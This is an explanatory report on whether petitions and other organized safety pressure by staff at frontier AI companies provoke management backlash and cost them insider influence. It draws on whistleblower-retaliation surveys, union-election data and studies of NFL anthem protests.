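# Management backlash and loss of insider influence from organized safety pressure at AI companies

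## Safety staff at AI companies and the two claims in dispute

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models employ people to work out how those models could do harm. Some of these employees believe that the technology could kill or disempower everyone and that their employer is moving too fast. They can argue this privately in meetings and memos, but in 2026 many acted together publicly, through petitions and open letters. People who share their worries disagree about whether this was wise. Some expect managers to respond by excluding safety-minded staff from decisions they used to influence. Others doubt that these staff had much influence to begin with.

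### Who the safety staff are

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The word "lab" dates from their early years. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes companies that began as idealistic research groups with a culture of openness. The name no longer fits companies of their size. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts its market value at around $1 trillion after its stock-market debut in November.

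A safety team at an AI company works to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own models. The work covered in 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) includes research on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). It also includes writing the rules for releasing a model and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A well-known example of a safety team was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under control once they surpass human ability, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

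Many of these people come from what insiders call the safety community, a network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and forums, inside and outside the labs, concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and has funded and staffed much of the work on AI risk. Anthropic came out of this community. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, and Nolan reports that most of the early staff came from the safety community.

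People who fear AI have several reasons to work at the companies building it. 80,000 Hours points out that a safety researcher inside a lab gets stronger models, more computing power and more information than anyone outside, and works close to the people who decide whether to adopt the results. Another reason is the hope that one careful company can lead the others to be more careful. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, a set of rules tying the development and release of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, recalls colleagues who feared that less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped. The pay is also very good, and 80,000 Hours warns that some people stay longer than they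 think they should because of it.

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 after about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future, and judged that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He took the job anyway because he thought Anthropic was plausibly the best place for him to help, though he conceded that it may already be absorbing too much of the safety community's talent.

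By late 2026, relations between the labs and this community had soured on several sides. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), by contrast, objects that the movement has grown too close to the companies. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for spreading AI "doom". A manager may therefore keep the safety community at a distance for reasons other than staff petitions.

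### How insiders change decisions, and how they protest

Insider influence is the ability of an employee to change a company decision from within, by advice, research, review or access to leaders.

Safety staff influence a company most directly by advising its leaders. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but attributed the company's policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. Such disputes over credit are normal because leaders rarely record whose advice they took.

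Research influences a company when its results end up in the product. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write the specification for Claude, which sets out the character and conduct the developers want from the company's AI model. Such work can matter without anyone having to win an argument with the chief executive, although managers decide which projects get people and computing power.

Safety staff have a say in the review before a model's release, when delay is most damaging. They test the model for dangerous abilities, and under a policy like Anthropic's, the safeguards the company must have in place depend on what they find. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model, Astra 6.1. Jasper Jackson wrote in the newsletter Transformer that this looked like the right decision but that OpenAI should not be the one to make it. Cancelling a model is about the largest effect a review could have,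 though outsiders cannot tell from the cancellation alone whose advice prevailed.

Informal access is harder to define and may matter more than the rest. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, reports that on June 1, 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post on the company's approach to AI policy. Staff who see a draft can object before the company has publicly committed itself, rather than only complain after publication.

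The main dispute is over how much influence safety staff have inside AI companies, and even the community's own career advisers have wavered on it. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance among the advantages of working there. The August 2024 version of its advice dropped that item and said that a wish to influence the company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. A newer 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, sounds more hopeful. It tells lab employees that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon", and gives the example of OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained commitments in return. Those staff spoke up both privately and publicly, so the case is poor evidence for what quiet advice can do by itself.

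An employee who disagrees with the company can act on it in several ways, which carry different risks. Individual voice means raising a concern in one's own name, with a manager or in an internal channel. At AI companies it often extends to social media, because the companies have let prized researchers post rather freely. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization, as when an engineer tells a regulator that the company has hidden a serious incident. Merely thinking the company's strategy is reckless usually does not make an employee a whistleblower. Employees who resign lose their access but can talk more freely, within the limits of any agreements they have made with the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction and announced it in a post on September 9, 2026. *Anthropic Researcher's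 Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits the post with starting a surge of public attention.

Organized safety pressure is joint action by staff to change a company's conduct on safety, through petitions, coordinated statements, unions or refusals to do certain work. The largest recent example is the "pacing the frontier" petition, which more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, by Curi's count. Pacing means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. The forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* argues that most schemes for making a lab more accountable need the lab's cooperation, whereas workers can put pressure on a lab without it by withholding their labour. Top researchers are scarce enough to make that threat credible, but it is less clear that a typical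 member of a safety team is equally hard to replace.

The distinctions are often unclear in practice. Coxon left Anthropic alone, but several colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his concerns, and to managers that may have looked much like a campaign.

### What backlash would look like

Backlash here means management's adverse response to pressure. It can take four forms, and each would leave different traces.

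Distrust of safety teams is the hardest to observe because it is a state of mind in which managers come to suspect the team's motives and discount its warnings. Outsiders would have to infer it from conduct, such as leaders handing release reviews to another department, overruling objections without answering them, or breaking up a team and scattering its members. Leaked messages in which executives question the team's loyalty would be better evidence than any reorganization, since companies reorganize for many reasons.

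Affiliation screening means rejecting or disfavouring job candidates because of their ties to the safety community. A commenter under the forum post *Unions for AI safety?* predicted that if safety-minded people get a reputation for wanting to slow the company down, hiring teams "will likely start filtering out" many of them. The clearest sign would be a written instruction to recruiters, or interviewers who ask about effective altruism and mark candidates down for the answer. A fall in hires from the community would be much weaker evidence, because candidates may have stopped applying, as some prominent people are urging them to do.

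Restricted information means that managers tell safety staff less about models, plans and incidents, or narrow what staff may share with outsiders. Researchers might lose access to internal channels, or learn of a launch only on the day it happens. A third-party evaluator, an outside organization that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety practice, might receive less detailed material. These restrictions have a strong innocent explanation, since labs have good reason to fear theft and leaks, and many safety researchers want tighter security themselves. Managers can therefore use a single new rule both to improve security and to retaliate against safety staff.

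Sidelining or dismissing critics affects particular people. A critic may lose a project, a place in a meeting, or their job, or get a poor review after years of good ones. If this happens soon after the criticism, the timing may suggest retaliation. It would be more informative to check whether colleagues who broke the same rule as the critic, but had criticized nobody, kept their jobs.

All four count only if they are a change from what came before. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. That was a serious restraint, but it cannot have been a response to the petitions of 2026. Ordinary conditions of employment do not count either. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed to get the company's approval for public writing about his work there,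 and he kept the freedom to write on other subjects in his own name. If Anthropic tightened such terms after a petition, that would be worth recording as a sign.

### The two claims

The first claim is that organizing destroys influence worth keeping. On this view, managers listen to safety staff because they regard them as loyal colleagues with a specialist concern. After joint public action, managers see them as an opposing faction, and the four forms of backlash follow. Managers also come to suspect colleagues who did not take part, and they turn away later applicants. The lab goes on building the same models with fewer cautious people involved. People who hold this view cite as precedent November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back within days. 80,000 Hours gives a milder warning that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations often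 make no difference and "could backfire".

The second claim is that safety staff have little influence to lose. On this view, a lab listens to them when their advice is convenient and overrules them when it threatens a launch, so a quiet insider gives up almost nothing by organizing. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues bluntly that employees who dislike their orders can "abide, or get fired", while their presence helps the company recruit idealists and reassure politicians. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, takes a gentler view in his open letter *Bengio* (2026). He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but judges that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough. He concludes that people who put safety first should leave, so someone who accepts the second claim might quit rather than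 organize.

These claims are hard to test because it is hard to tell why a critic was fired. A company can fire a critic for misconduct, for the criticism, or for both, as when managers enforce a rule that they would have waived for a quieter employee. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The company said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes that they were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Korbak said he was told only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a third-party evaluator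 that OpenAI had brought in. OpenAI did not give specifics publicly either, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders rarely see the personnel file that might settle such a case, and they almost never see the files of colleagues who did the same thing and stayed. Most employees rarely see these files either. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement over safety. People who have seen a colleague punished, or believe they have, may stop speaking up. This chilling effect can occur even when the company had good grounds, because employees judge by what they can see.

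## What studies of retaliation against employees who speak up have found

Since at least 1980, researchers have asked employees what happened to them after they spoke up. They call raising a concern or proposal at work "employee voice", which includes whistleblowing. Retaliation is any harm an employee suffers for speaking up, from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal. Hardly any of the employees studied worked on AI, and most spoke up alone. Their experience is still relevant because both claims about AI companies involve assumptions about how managers normally treat critics.

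### How often employees report retaliation

Some of the oldest figures come from a 1980 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which protects US civil servants from improper treatment. The survey asked federal employees about reporting illegal or wasteful activity. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) found that 55% of those who had made a report and become known as its source believed that nothing happened to them as a result. About 11% said they got credit for it, and the remaining third or so described other outcomes. Later surveys had similar results. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle* compares 1992 with 2010, and in both years about one in three of the employees who thought others had identified them perceived threats or acts of reprisal. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, two management scholars who did much to establish the field, drew on surveys of this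 kind.

The most quoted figures on retaliation in private business come from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American organization that has surveyed workers about misconduct since 1994. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) covers 2,845 employees of US for-profit companies, surveyed between August 2022 and January 2023. Of these employees, 46% had observed misconduct, and 64% of those observers reported it. Of the roughly 840 people who reported misconduct, 49% perceived retaliation afterwards. ECI ran the same survey with 75,495 employees in 42 countries, and its report *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) gives a median retaliation rate of 46%.

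The Institute of Business Ethics, a British organization, found less retaliation. Its 2024 survey included 753 people in the UK. Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported* reports that 29% of those who raised a concern there said they had suffered retaliation or some personal disadvantage. The institute's *Ethics at Work 2024* reports that across all 16 countries surveyed, 71% of people who spoke up were satisfied with the outcome, up from 62% in 2021.

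In a 2008 study, Michael Rehg, Near, Miceli and James Van Scotter surveyed a US military unit in the Midwest with 9,900 employees, two-thirds of them civilians, and received 3,288 responses. According to a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS, 37% of respondents had observed wrongdoing within the previous year. The retaliation that employees described was mostly undramatic. Of those who suffered it, 15% got a poor performance appraisal, 14% came under tighter scrutiny from management, 11% found that co-workers stopped socializing with them, and 10% had information withheld that they needed to do their jobs.

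The highest rates of retaliation come from studies of people who took their complaint outside the company. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought each fraud to light. In 27 cases it was an employee, and ten of those cases never had the whistleblower's name made public. In 82% of the other 17, the employee lost the job, quit under duress or ended up with significantly altered responsibilities.

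*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, studied a much larger group, up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act. This US law lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. By the whistleblowers' own account, companies refrained from retaliating in only 21% of cases. They fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16%, threatened them in about 10% and demoted them in about 6%. Most companies ignored the problem, and only 6% opened an internal investigation.

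### Why the rates run from 8% to 82%

Reported retaliation rates differ partly because they are shares of different groups. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing Number of Federal Employees Report an Increase in Discrimination* cites an MSPB finding that perceptions of reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016, but the same agency had put the 2010 rate at about a third. The smaller number appears to be a share of everyone who answered the question, and most federal employees have never reported anything. MSPB's *The Perceived Incidence of Prohibited Personnel Practices*, which describes the 2016 survey of 14,473 employees, notes that people can perceive this kind of retaliation only if they believe somebody blew the whistle. A retaliation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all staff, of those who spoke up, or of those whom management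 knew to have spoken up.

Changes in the survey questions make comparisons over time just as unreliable. The US retaliation rate in ECI's survey series was 22% in 2011, as the CFA Institute noted at the time, and ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) reported a rise from 22% in 2013 to 44% in 2017. For 2020, the EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022) gives 79%, citing ECI's 2021 report, but ECI's 2024 report gives 66%. The 2024 report covers only for-profit companies, which may explain part of the gap, and ECI has also said that it updated its questions about retaliation in the last two rounds. Retaliation probably did not become three and a half times as common between 2013 and 2020. The fall to 49% by 2023 deserves similar caution, although ECI reports both figures in that comparison together.

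Between 21% and 25% of respondents in ECI's latest US survey named each of the five most common forms of retaliation, which included being ignored by co-workers, verbal abuse from co-workers, and exclusion by a supervisor from decisions or work. An employee whose co-workers ignore them counts the same in the overall retaliation rate as one who loses a career. The reports also rely on employees' own judgments about motive. Some people will blame a deserved bad review on their complaint, and others will never learn why a promotion went to someone else, so the reported rate could be too high or too low.

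Surveys and case files also miss different people. ECI surveys only people who currently work at least 20 hours a week, and it asks about their present organization. Someone fired for complaining is likely to be out of work or answering about a new job. Workplace surveys are therefore weakest on dismissal, the form of retaliation that matters most in the dispute over AI companies. Lawsuits and news archives leave out the cases that went well, because an employee whose manager listens and fixes the problem has no reason to sue or call a reporter.

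For the same reason, it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to going outside. ECI reports that in its earlier research, retaliation was more likely the more places an employee reported a problem to. Managers may punish escalation, or people may escalate when their managers are already hostile. ECI's advice fits the first reading better, since ECI recommends acting swiftly so that employees don't need to make further reports.

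The 82% figure, which people often quote as a measure of the harm whistleblowers suffer, represents 14 of 17 named cases, and one executive, Donald McLendon, appears in more than one of them. The 14 include a HealthSouth vice president who received a 27-month prison sentence and would hardly have kept his position whatever he had said. They also include the newly appointed chief executive of ICG, who resigned after forcing the company to reveal its problems and was running another company within a year. The count also errs in the other direction, because Dyck and his co-authors put the finance chief of JDN Realty among the three who did not lose out, although he won $2.3 million in a suit for wrongful dismissal. They concede that in some cases they cannot tell whether the company fired the employee for speaking up or the employee spoke up in revenge for the firing.

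In surveys, about a third to a half of employees who report misconduct say they suffered for it, often in small ways. Among those whose disputes with their employer reach court or the newspapers, the share is around four-fifths. AI researchers' petitions and social media posts fall somewhere between these two cases, since they are public but usually don't accuse anyone of a crime.

### Which employees suffer most

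Rehg and his colleagues tested whether retaliation was more severe when the whistleblower had little power or little support from colleagues, when the wrongdoing was serious or affected the whistleblower directly, and when the wrongdoer was powerful. Both men and women faced harsher retaliation when they lacked support from others. Rank protected men, but "even if the woman had significant power within the organization, she still wasn't protected," Miceli said. All these findings come from one organization, according to the INFORMS summary, and a military unit has an unusually formal hierarchy.

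In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a 2005 meta-analysis, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. They concluded that the circumstances of a case predict retaliation better than the traits of the person who speaks up. They also found that the factors associated with intending to blow the whistle differ from those associated with actually doing it, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people what they would do. In Gallup's surveys, employees overwhelmingly say that they would report unethical behaviour, but Wetherell and Pendell, in *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, found that only 40% of those who knew of any had reported it.

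The best evidence on whistleblowers' long-run income comes from Dey and colleagues, who compared each whistleblower with people in similar positions at the same company when the lawsuit began. One, five and ten years later, the whistleblowers' annual income was between 7.3% and 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500. Income was measured as the median for the neighbourhood where the person lived, so the figures miss anyone who earned less but did not move. Nearly all of the loss fell on rank-and-file employees, while middle and upper managers lost little. The researchers also located online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find a new job. The new job was as good as the old one or better for 52% of them, and worse for 10%. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile up to date, but the findings still do not fit the common belief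 that whistleblowers never work again.

Reputation, like rank, may protect people who speak up. Dyck and colleagues also followed 20 financial analysts who had exposed frauds at companies they covered, and compared them with 397 other analysts covering the same companies. Half of the whistleblowers already held "All Star" status in an influential industry ranking, compared with 9.8% of the others. Over the next two years, the whistleblowers were less likely than comparable analysts to lose that status. Dyck and colleagues infer that successful analysts blow the whistle because they don't need to fear angering the companies. The evidence is thin, because it covers only 20 whistleblowers and the result depends on the statistical model. Analysts also work for banks, so the companies they criticize cannot fire them.

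Even people near the top of an organization do not always feel free to speak up. In a survey for the consultancy EY's *Global Integrity Report*, four in ten board members said that they had faced retaliation or seen adverse consequences for someone who reported misconduct, against 16% of employees. Board members were also more likely to have kept a concern to themselves, at 43% against 19%. They may simply see more misconduct, since serious reports tend to reach them.

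ECI observes that the share of reporting employees who perceive retaliation tends to rise when more employees report misconduct. Among US employees who work "on the road", for example at clients' sites, 78% reported the misconduct they saw, and 74% of those perceived retaliation. Among on-site staff the figures were 63% and 46%. If this pattern held generally, employees would not be safer when more of them spoke up. But only 261 respondents worked on the road, and the survey's percentages imply that little more than a hundred of them had reported anything. In the global survey, reporting rose by four percentage points after 2020 while the retaliation rate did not change. The link is too weak to support a prediction about petitions.

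### Why managers turn against a critic

In *Why good guys finish last*, Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011) write that retaliation is usually explained by power and dependence, with managers punishing people who are weaker than they are and whom the organization can do without. They argue that this explanation leaves out how managers justify retaliation to themselves, and what they think and feel about the critic. Later experiments support their argument.

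Ethan Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, distinguished challenging voice, which tries to change how things are done, from supportive voice, which defends or strengthens existing practice. In one field study and two experiments, managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who spoke up in challenging ways than to those who spoke up in supportive ways, and endorsed their ideas less. Managers saw the challengers as more threatening and less loyal, which accounted for the harsher ratings. The first claim about AI companies, that managers stop seeing safety staff as loyal colleagues once they campaign, depends on a similar mechanism. The findings also mean that the penalty begins before anyone organizes, since a researcher who argues privately but persistently against a launch is already using challenging voice.

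In *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Nathanael Fast, Burris and Caroline Bartel (2014) proposed that managers who doubt their own competence avoid criticism to protect their egos. Their field study found that such managers asked for less input and that their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, they led some participants to doubt their ability as managers and then presented them with an employee who offered suggestions. These participants judged the employee more harshly and were less willing to carry out the ideas. Because the researchers created the doubt themselves, the experiment supports a causal claim that the field study alone could not. The findings may not apply to the founder of a trillion-dollar company.

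How people respond to an objection depends on who raises it as well as how it is worded. Timothy Kundro and Nancy Rothbard showed participants an identically worded moral objection from a fictional colleague called either Kate or Kevin, and varied whether the colleague held a powerful position. Her Circle's *Women Whistleblowers Experience More Retaliation Than Men* reports that holding a powerful position protected Kevin from retaliation but not Kate, and that one participant wrote to her, "You are a petulant little child." The two researchers think that people see moral objectors as putting their own interests first, and that they resent this more in women.

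In a further variation, the objector presented the complaint as concern for the company's interests. Retaliation against women and against people of average power then fell, and it no longer differed by gender or power, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Research Points to Gender Disparities in Whistleblower Retaliation*. Kundro and Rothbard advise all objectors to frame their complaints this way. Participants only read about Kate for a few minutes and had no product launch to protect, so they may not have reacted as a manager who had worked with her for years would. But the result agrees with what Burris found about loyalty and with Rehg's finding that rank protected only men, both of which came from studies that used quite different methods.

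ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) reports a very strong association between management style and retaliation. Among employees who reported misconduct, 59% of those who saw their managers as highly suppressive of criticism perceived retaliation, compared with 22% of those who saw little suppression. Part of this association is built into the measure, because ECI's index of suppression includes whether supervisors tolerate retaliation.

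### What the fear of retaliation does

Most evidence on employee silence comes from asking people who stayed silent for their reasons. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 34% of those who had kept quiet about misconduct feared for their jobs, and 34% expected that nobody would act on what they said. These reasons call for different remedies, because a company that ended all retaliation could still hear nothing from employees who think it will ignore them. The second reason is more relevant to the dispute about AI companies, because employees who have concluded that quiet advice achieves nothing have little reason to protect their chance to give it.

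ECI's global survey found that 62% of employees saw at least one risk of personal harm when they considered whether to report misconduct. The most common reason, at 24%, was that their report would not stay confidential. Knowing of someone else who had suffered retaliation was a less common reason, and it is about as close as these surveys come to measuring the chilling effect. MSPB warns that employees are less likely to disclose wrongdoing if they believe they have seen others punished for doing so. This is plausible, but none of these studies compared people who had witnessed such punishment with similar people who had not.

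Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet by studying large increases in unemployment benefits in the United States. These increases make dismissal less costly for employees without changing how dangerous the workplace is or how vindictive the boss is. When benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that the additional complaints were not just frivolous. The effect was strongest at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation was already more likely.

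Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, could not count complaints that people never made, so they examined the quality of those that reached the federal regulator. When speaking up becomes riskier, people with weaker cases should drop out first, leaving stronger cases on average. This selectivity rose by more than 30% after North Carolina halved its unemployment benefits following the Great Recession. It also rose by 0.5% to 0.7% for each percentage point increase in unemployment. The effect of unemployment was larger in industries with more male employees and at workplaces with more male managers. The *American Economic Review* published the study in March 2026.

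Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied US states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and the researchers attribute 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to these protections. They argue that the threat of dismissal had let employers avoid part of the cost of an unsafe workplace.

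Low-paid workers are the least likely to speak up. Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed retail and food service employees and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards. Only 26.5% of those affected complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% went to a government agency. Unionized workers were eight times as likely to complain to the government.

### What carries over to AI researchers

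The studies of benefits and unemployment imply that people speak more freely when they can afford to lose their jobs. A well-known AI researcher can afford this better than almost any other employee, because their skills are scarce and a rival would probably hire them within weeks. This fits how readily AI employees signed the pacing petition and criticized their own employers on social media in 2026. A cashier who did the same would be taking a far greater risk, with far less in savings. Some AI employees are less free to speak despite their high salaries, for instance if much of their wealth is in unvested shares or if their right to live in the country depends on the job.

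But researchers who joined a lab to make it safer mainly fear losing access to models, information and decision-makers, rather than income. Unemployment benefits don't make up for that loss, and a rival's offer does so only if the rival gives them equal access and listens to them more. The forms of retaliation that surveys find most often also reduce access, as when a supervisor leaves the employee out of decisions or somebody stops passing on information. These forms are mild in an ordinary company, but for a safety researcher whose influence depends on hearing about a launch early, exclusion could do most of the harm of a dismissal and leave much less evidence.

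The findings on rank and reputation suggest that retaliation will harm some employees more than others. A celebrated researcher resembles the All Star analysts, and a senior manager resembles the executives in the False Claims Act study who suffered little damage. A junior member of a safety team has neither reputation nor rank as protection. If the pattern holds, famous colleagues who urge everyone to sign face less risk than the people they are persuading, and men face less risk than women.

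Most of this research concerns misconduct, but much of what safety staff raise at AI companies does not. They may think that training the next model is reckless, but it is usually legal and the chief executive has announced it publicly. Managers therefore have one less motive to retaliate, since nobody faces prison if the complaint succeeds. Employees also lose a protection, because a manager who punishes someone for reporting theft has to hide the reason, while one who sidelines someone for opposing the company's strategy can call it ordinary management. Burris's distinction between challenging and supportive voice is a better guide to these cases. A safety researcher who finds a flaw and helps fix it before launch is supportive, while one who asks the company to stop training larger models is extremely challenging.

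The advice to speak for the company's interests is easier to follow at an AI lab than at most firms, because the labs have publicly committed themselves to safety. An employee can cite the company's own scaling policy and ask the company to follow it. But it is harder to argue that slowing down is in the company's interest when a competitor may not slow down too. Managers may also suspect that the employee's first loyalty is to effective altruism or the wider safety community, which is the kind of suspicion the advice is meant to remove.

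The finding most favourable to organizing is that whistleblowers in the military unit suffered less retaliation when they had more support from colleagues. AI researchers who speak up often have hundreds of sympathetic co-workers. But Rehg and his colleagues measured support for individuals who had reported a particular wrong, and managers may tolerate a popular critic but still see a coordinated group as a threat.

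Auditors who expose a client's fraud offer a parallel for third-party evaluators of AI labs. Dyck and colleagues found that the company changed auditors in half of these cases, compared with about 15% at fraudulent companies generally and 5% at all large companies. Exposing the fraud also did not measurably help the auditor win new clients. There were only 16 such auditors, but the incentive to stay quiet is clear. The labs' evaluators are in a weaker position, because a public company must have an auditor, while a lab can often decide how much access to give an evaluator, or whether to give any.

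Under the backlash argument, people who never complained would also be harmed, because managers would come to distrust quiet colleagues and applicants whose résumés list a fellowship associated with the protesters. Studies of retaliation track the person who spoke up and sometimes survey bystanders about whether they are afraid, but they do not track the bystanders' own standing with management. Evidence on whether managers penalize a whole group for the protests of some of its members has to come from companies where employees have organized.

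## How technology companies have answered organized staff since 2018

Staff usually act as a group because a company can dismiss one critic more easily than a thousand. But managers may also find a group more threatening, and respond by firing its leaders or telling all staff less. Research on union drives and workplace protests gives some idea of how these effects compare, though hardly any of it concerns AI. Google's history since 2018 is more relevant because the company owns a frontier lab and its staff have repeatedly protested about how it uses AI.

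### Firings during union drives

The largest body of evidence comes from US elections in which employees vote on whether a union should represent them. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, supervises these elections, and employers cannot legally fire anyone for supporting the union. *No Holds Barred* (Bronfenbrenner, 2009) used a random sample of 1,004 elections from 1999 to 2003, each with at least 50 eligible voters. The lead union organizers completed surveys on 562 of them. Employers dismissed workers in 34% of the campaigns, threatened to close the workplace in 57%, and threatened to cut pay or benefits in 47%. In 63%, supervisors questioned workers in one-on-one meetings about who supported the union.

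Union organizers have an interest in making employers look ruthless. Bronfenbrenner replies that NLRB decisions and other documents have repeatedly confirmed the organizers' accounts, and that employers are unlikely to admit illegal acts in a survey. *Unlawful* (2019) avoided the problem by counting official charges. It was published by the Economic Policy Institute, a pro-union think tank that also published Bronfenbrenner's study. *Unlawful* took 3,620 election filings from 2016 and 2017 and looked for charges against an employer of the same name in the same city and state. Employers were charged with breaking labour law in 41.5% of elections, and with an illegal firing in between 19.9% and 29.6%, depending on how broadly firing is defined.

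These charges are only allegations, but 45% of those in Bronfenbrenner's sample ended in a settlement or a ruling for the union. The institute has since published a newer fact sheet and withdrawn it. *EPI retracts fact sheet on employer violations in union elections* cites inaccurate data and refers readers to the earlier research.

At least one worker was dismissed in a third of the campaigns in Bronfenbrenner's sample, but each campaign covered at least 50 workers, so the risk to any one of them was probably far lower than for the lone whistleblowers who ended up in court. The institute's breakdown by size also suggests that the average member of a big group is safer than the average member of a small one. Employers faced charges in 35.5% of completed elections among ten or fewer employees and in 54.4% of those among more than 60, so groups at least six times as large were only about one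 and a half times as likely to produce a charge. However, a single charge can cover several firings, and leaders are surely less safe than the average member. Union members also vote in secret, whereas people who sign an open letter usually give their names.

Not all employers behaved this way. Bronfenbrenner found that public-sector workers organized with relatively little coercion, mostly in states where the employer had to recognize a union once a majority had signed cards. Backlash seems to depend partly on what an employer can gain from it and what it costs. It cost little in the private sector, where the worst penalty in her sample was back pay averaging a few thousand dollars per employee. Enforcement has since weakened further. Center for American Progress' *The NLRB Is Throwing Out Charges* reports that the agency dismissed 34.7% of the union charges against employers that it closed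 between January 2025 and April 2026, up 14.2 percentage points from 2024. These figures exclude charges that unions withdrew.

### Employees who protest for a cause

Most union drives are about pay and conditions, while safety petitions ask a company to change how it affects the outside world, so protests by American football players are a closer comparison. In 2016, players in the National Football League began kneeling during the national anthem to protest against racial inequality and police brutality. In *The Career Consequences of Workplace Protest Participation*, Rheinhardt, Poskanzer and Briscoe (2023) followed everyone on a team roster that season until 2019, including the first 50 players to kneel. They controlled for performance, salary, experience and contract, and found that protesters' odds of leaving their team in any given year were 59% higher than those of comparable players.

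The penalty depended heavily on the employer. The researchers scored each team's likely sympathy for the protest, using the race of its coaches and general manager, its owner's political donations and its fans' politics. On teams well below average in sympathy, their model predicts that 45% of protesters would leave in a given year, compared with 30% of other players. On teams well above average, the two groups left at about the same rate. University of Colorado Boulder's *The NFL's 'take a knee' movement and its impact on workplace protest* (2023) adds that players who protested on less supportive teams earned less over the next five years than players on more supportive ones.

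Players chose whether to kneel, so the study cannot prove that kneeling caused them to lose their places. It does rule out one alternative explanation, that players felt free to protest because they expected to leave anyway, because those in the last year of their contracts were no more likely to kneel than the rest.

Protesting in larger numbers may not have helped players much. In 2017 President Trump called for teams to fire the protesters, and entire teams demonstrated in response, joined by many coaches and owners. Rheinhardt and her colleagues left that season out because they thought decision-makers had begun to judge the protests differently. But Niven (2020), in *Stifling Workplace Activism*, compared players who protested in 2017 with others of similar performance and found the protesters more likely to take a pay cut in their next contract. Either some owners who demonstrated with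 their players later paid them less, or the pay cuts came from other owners.

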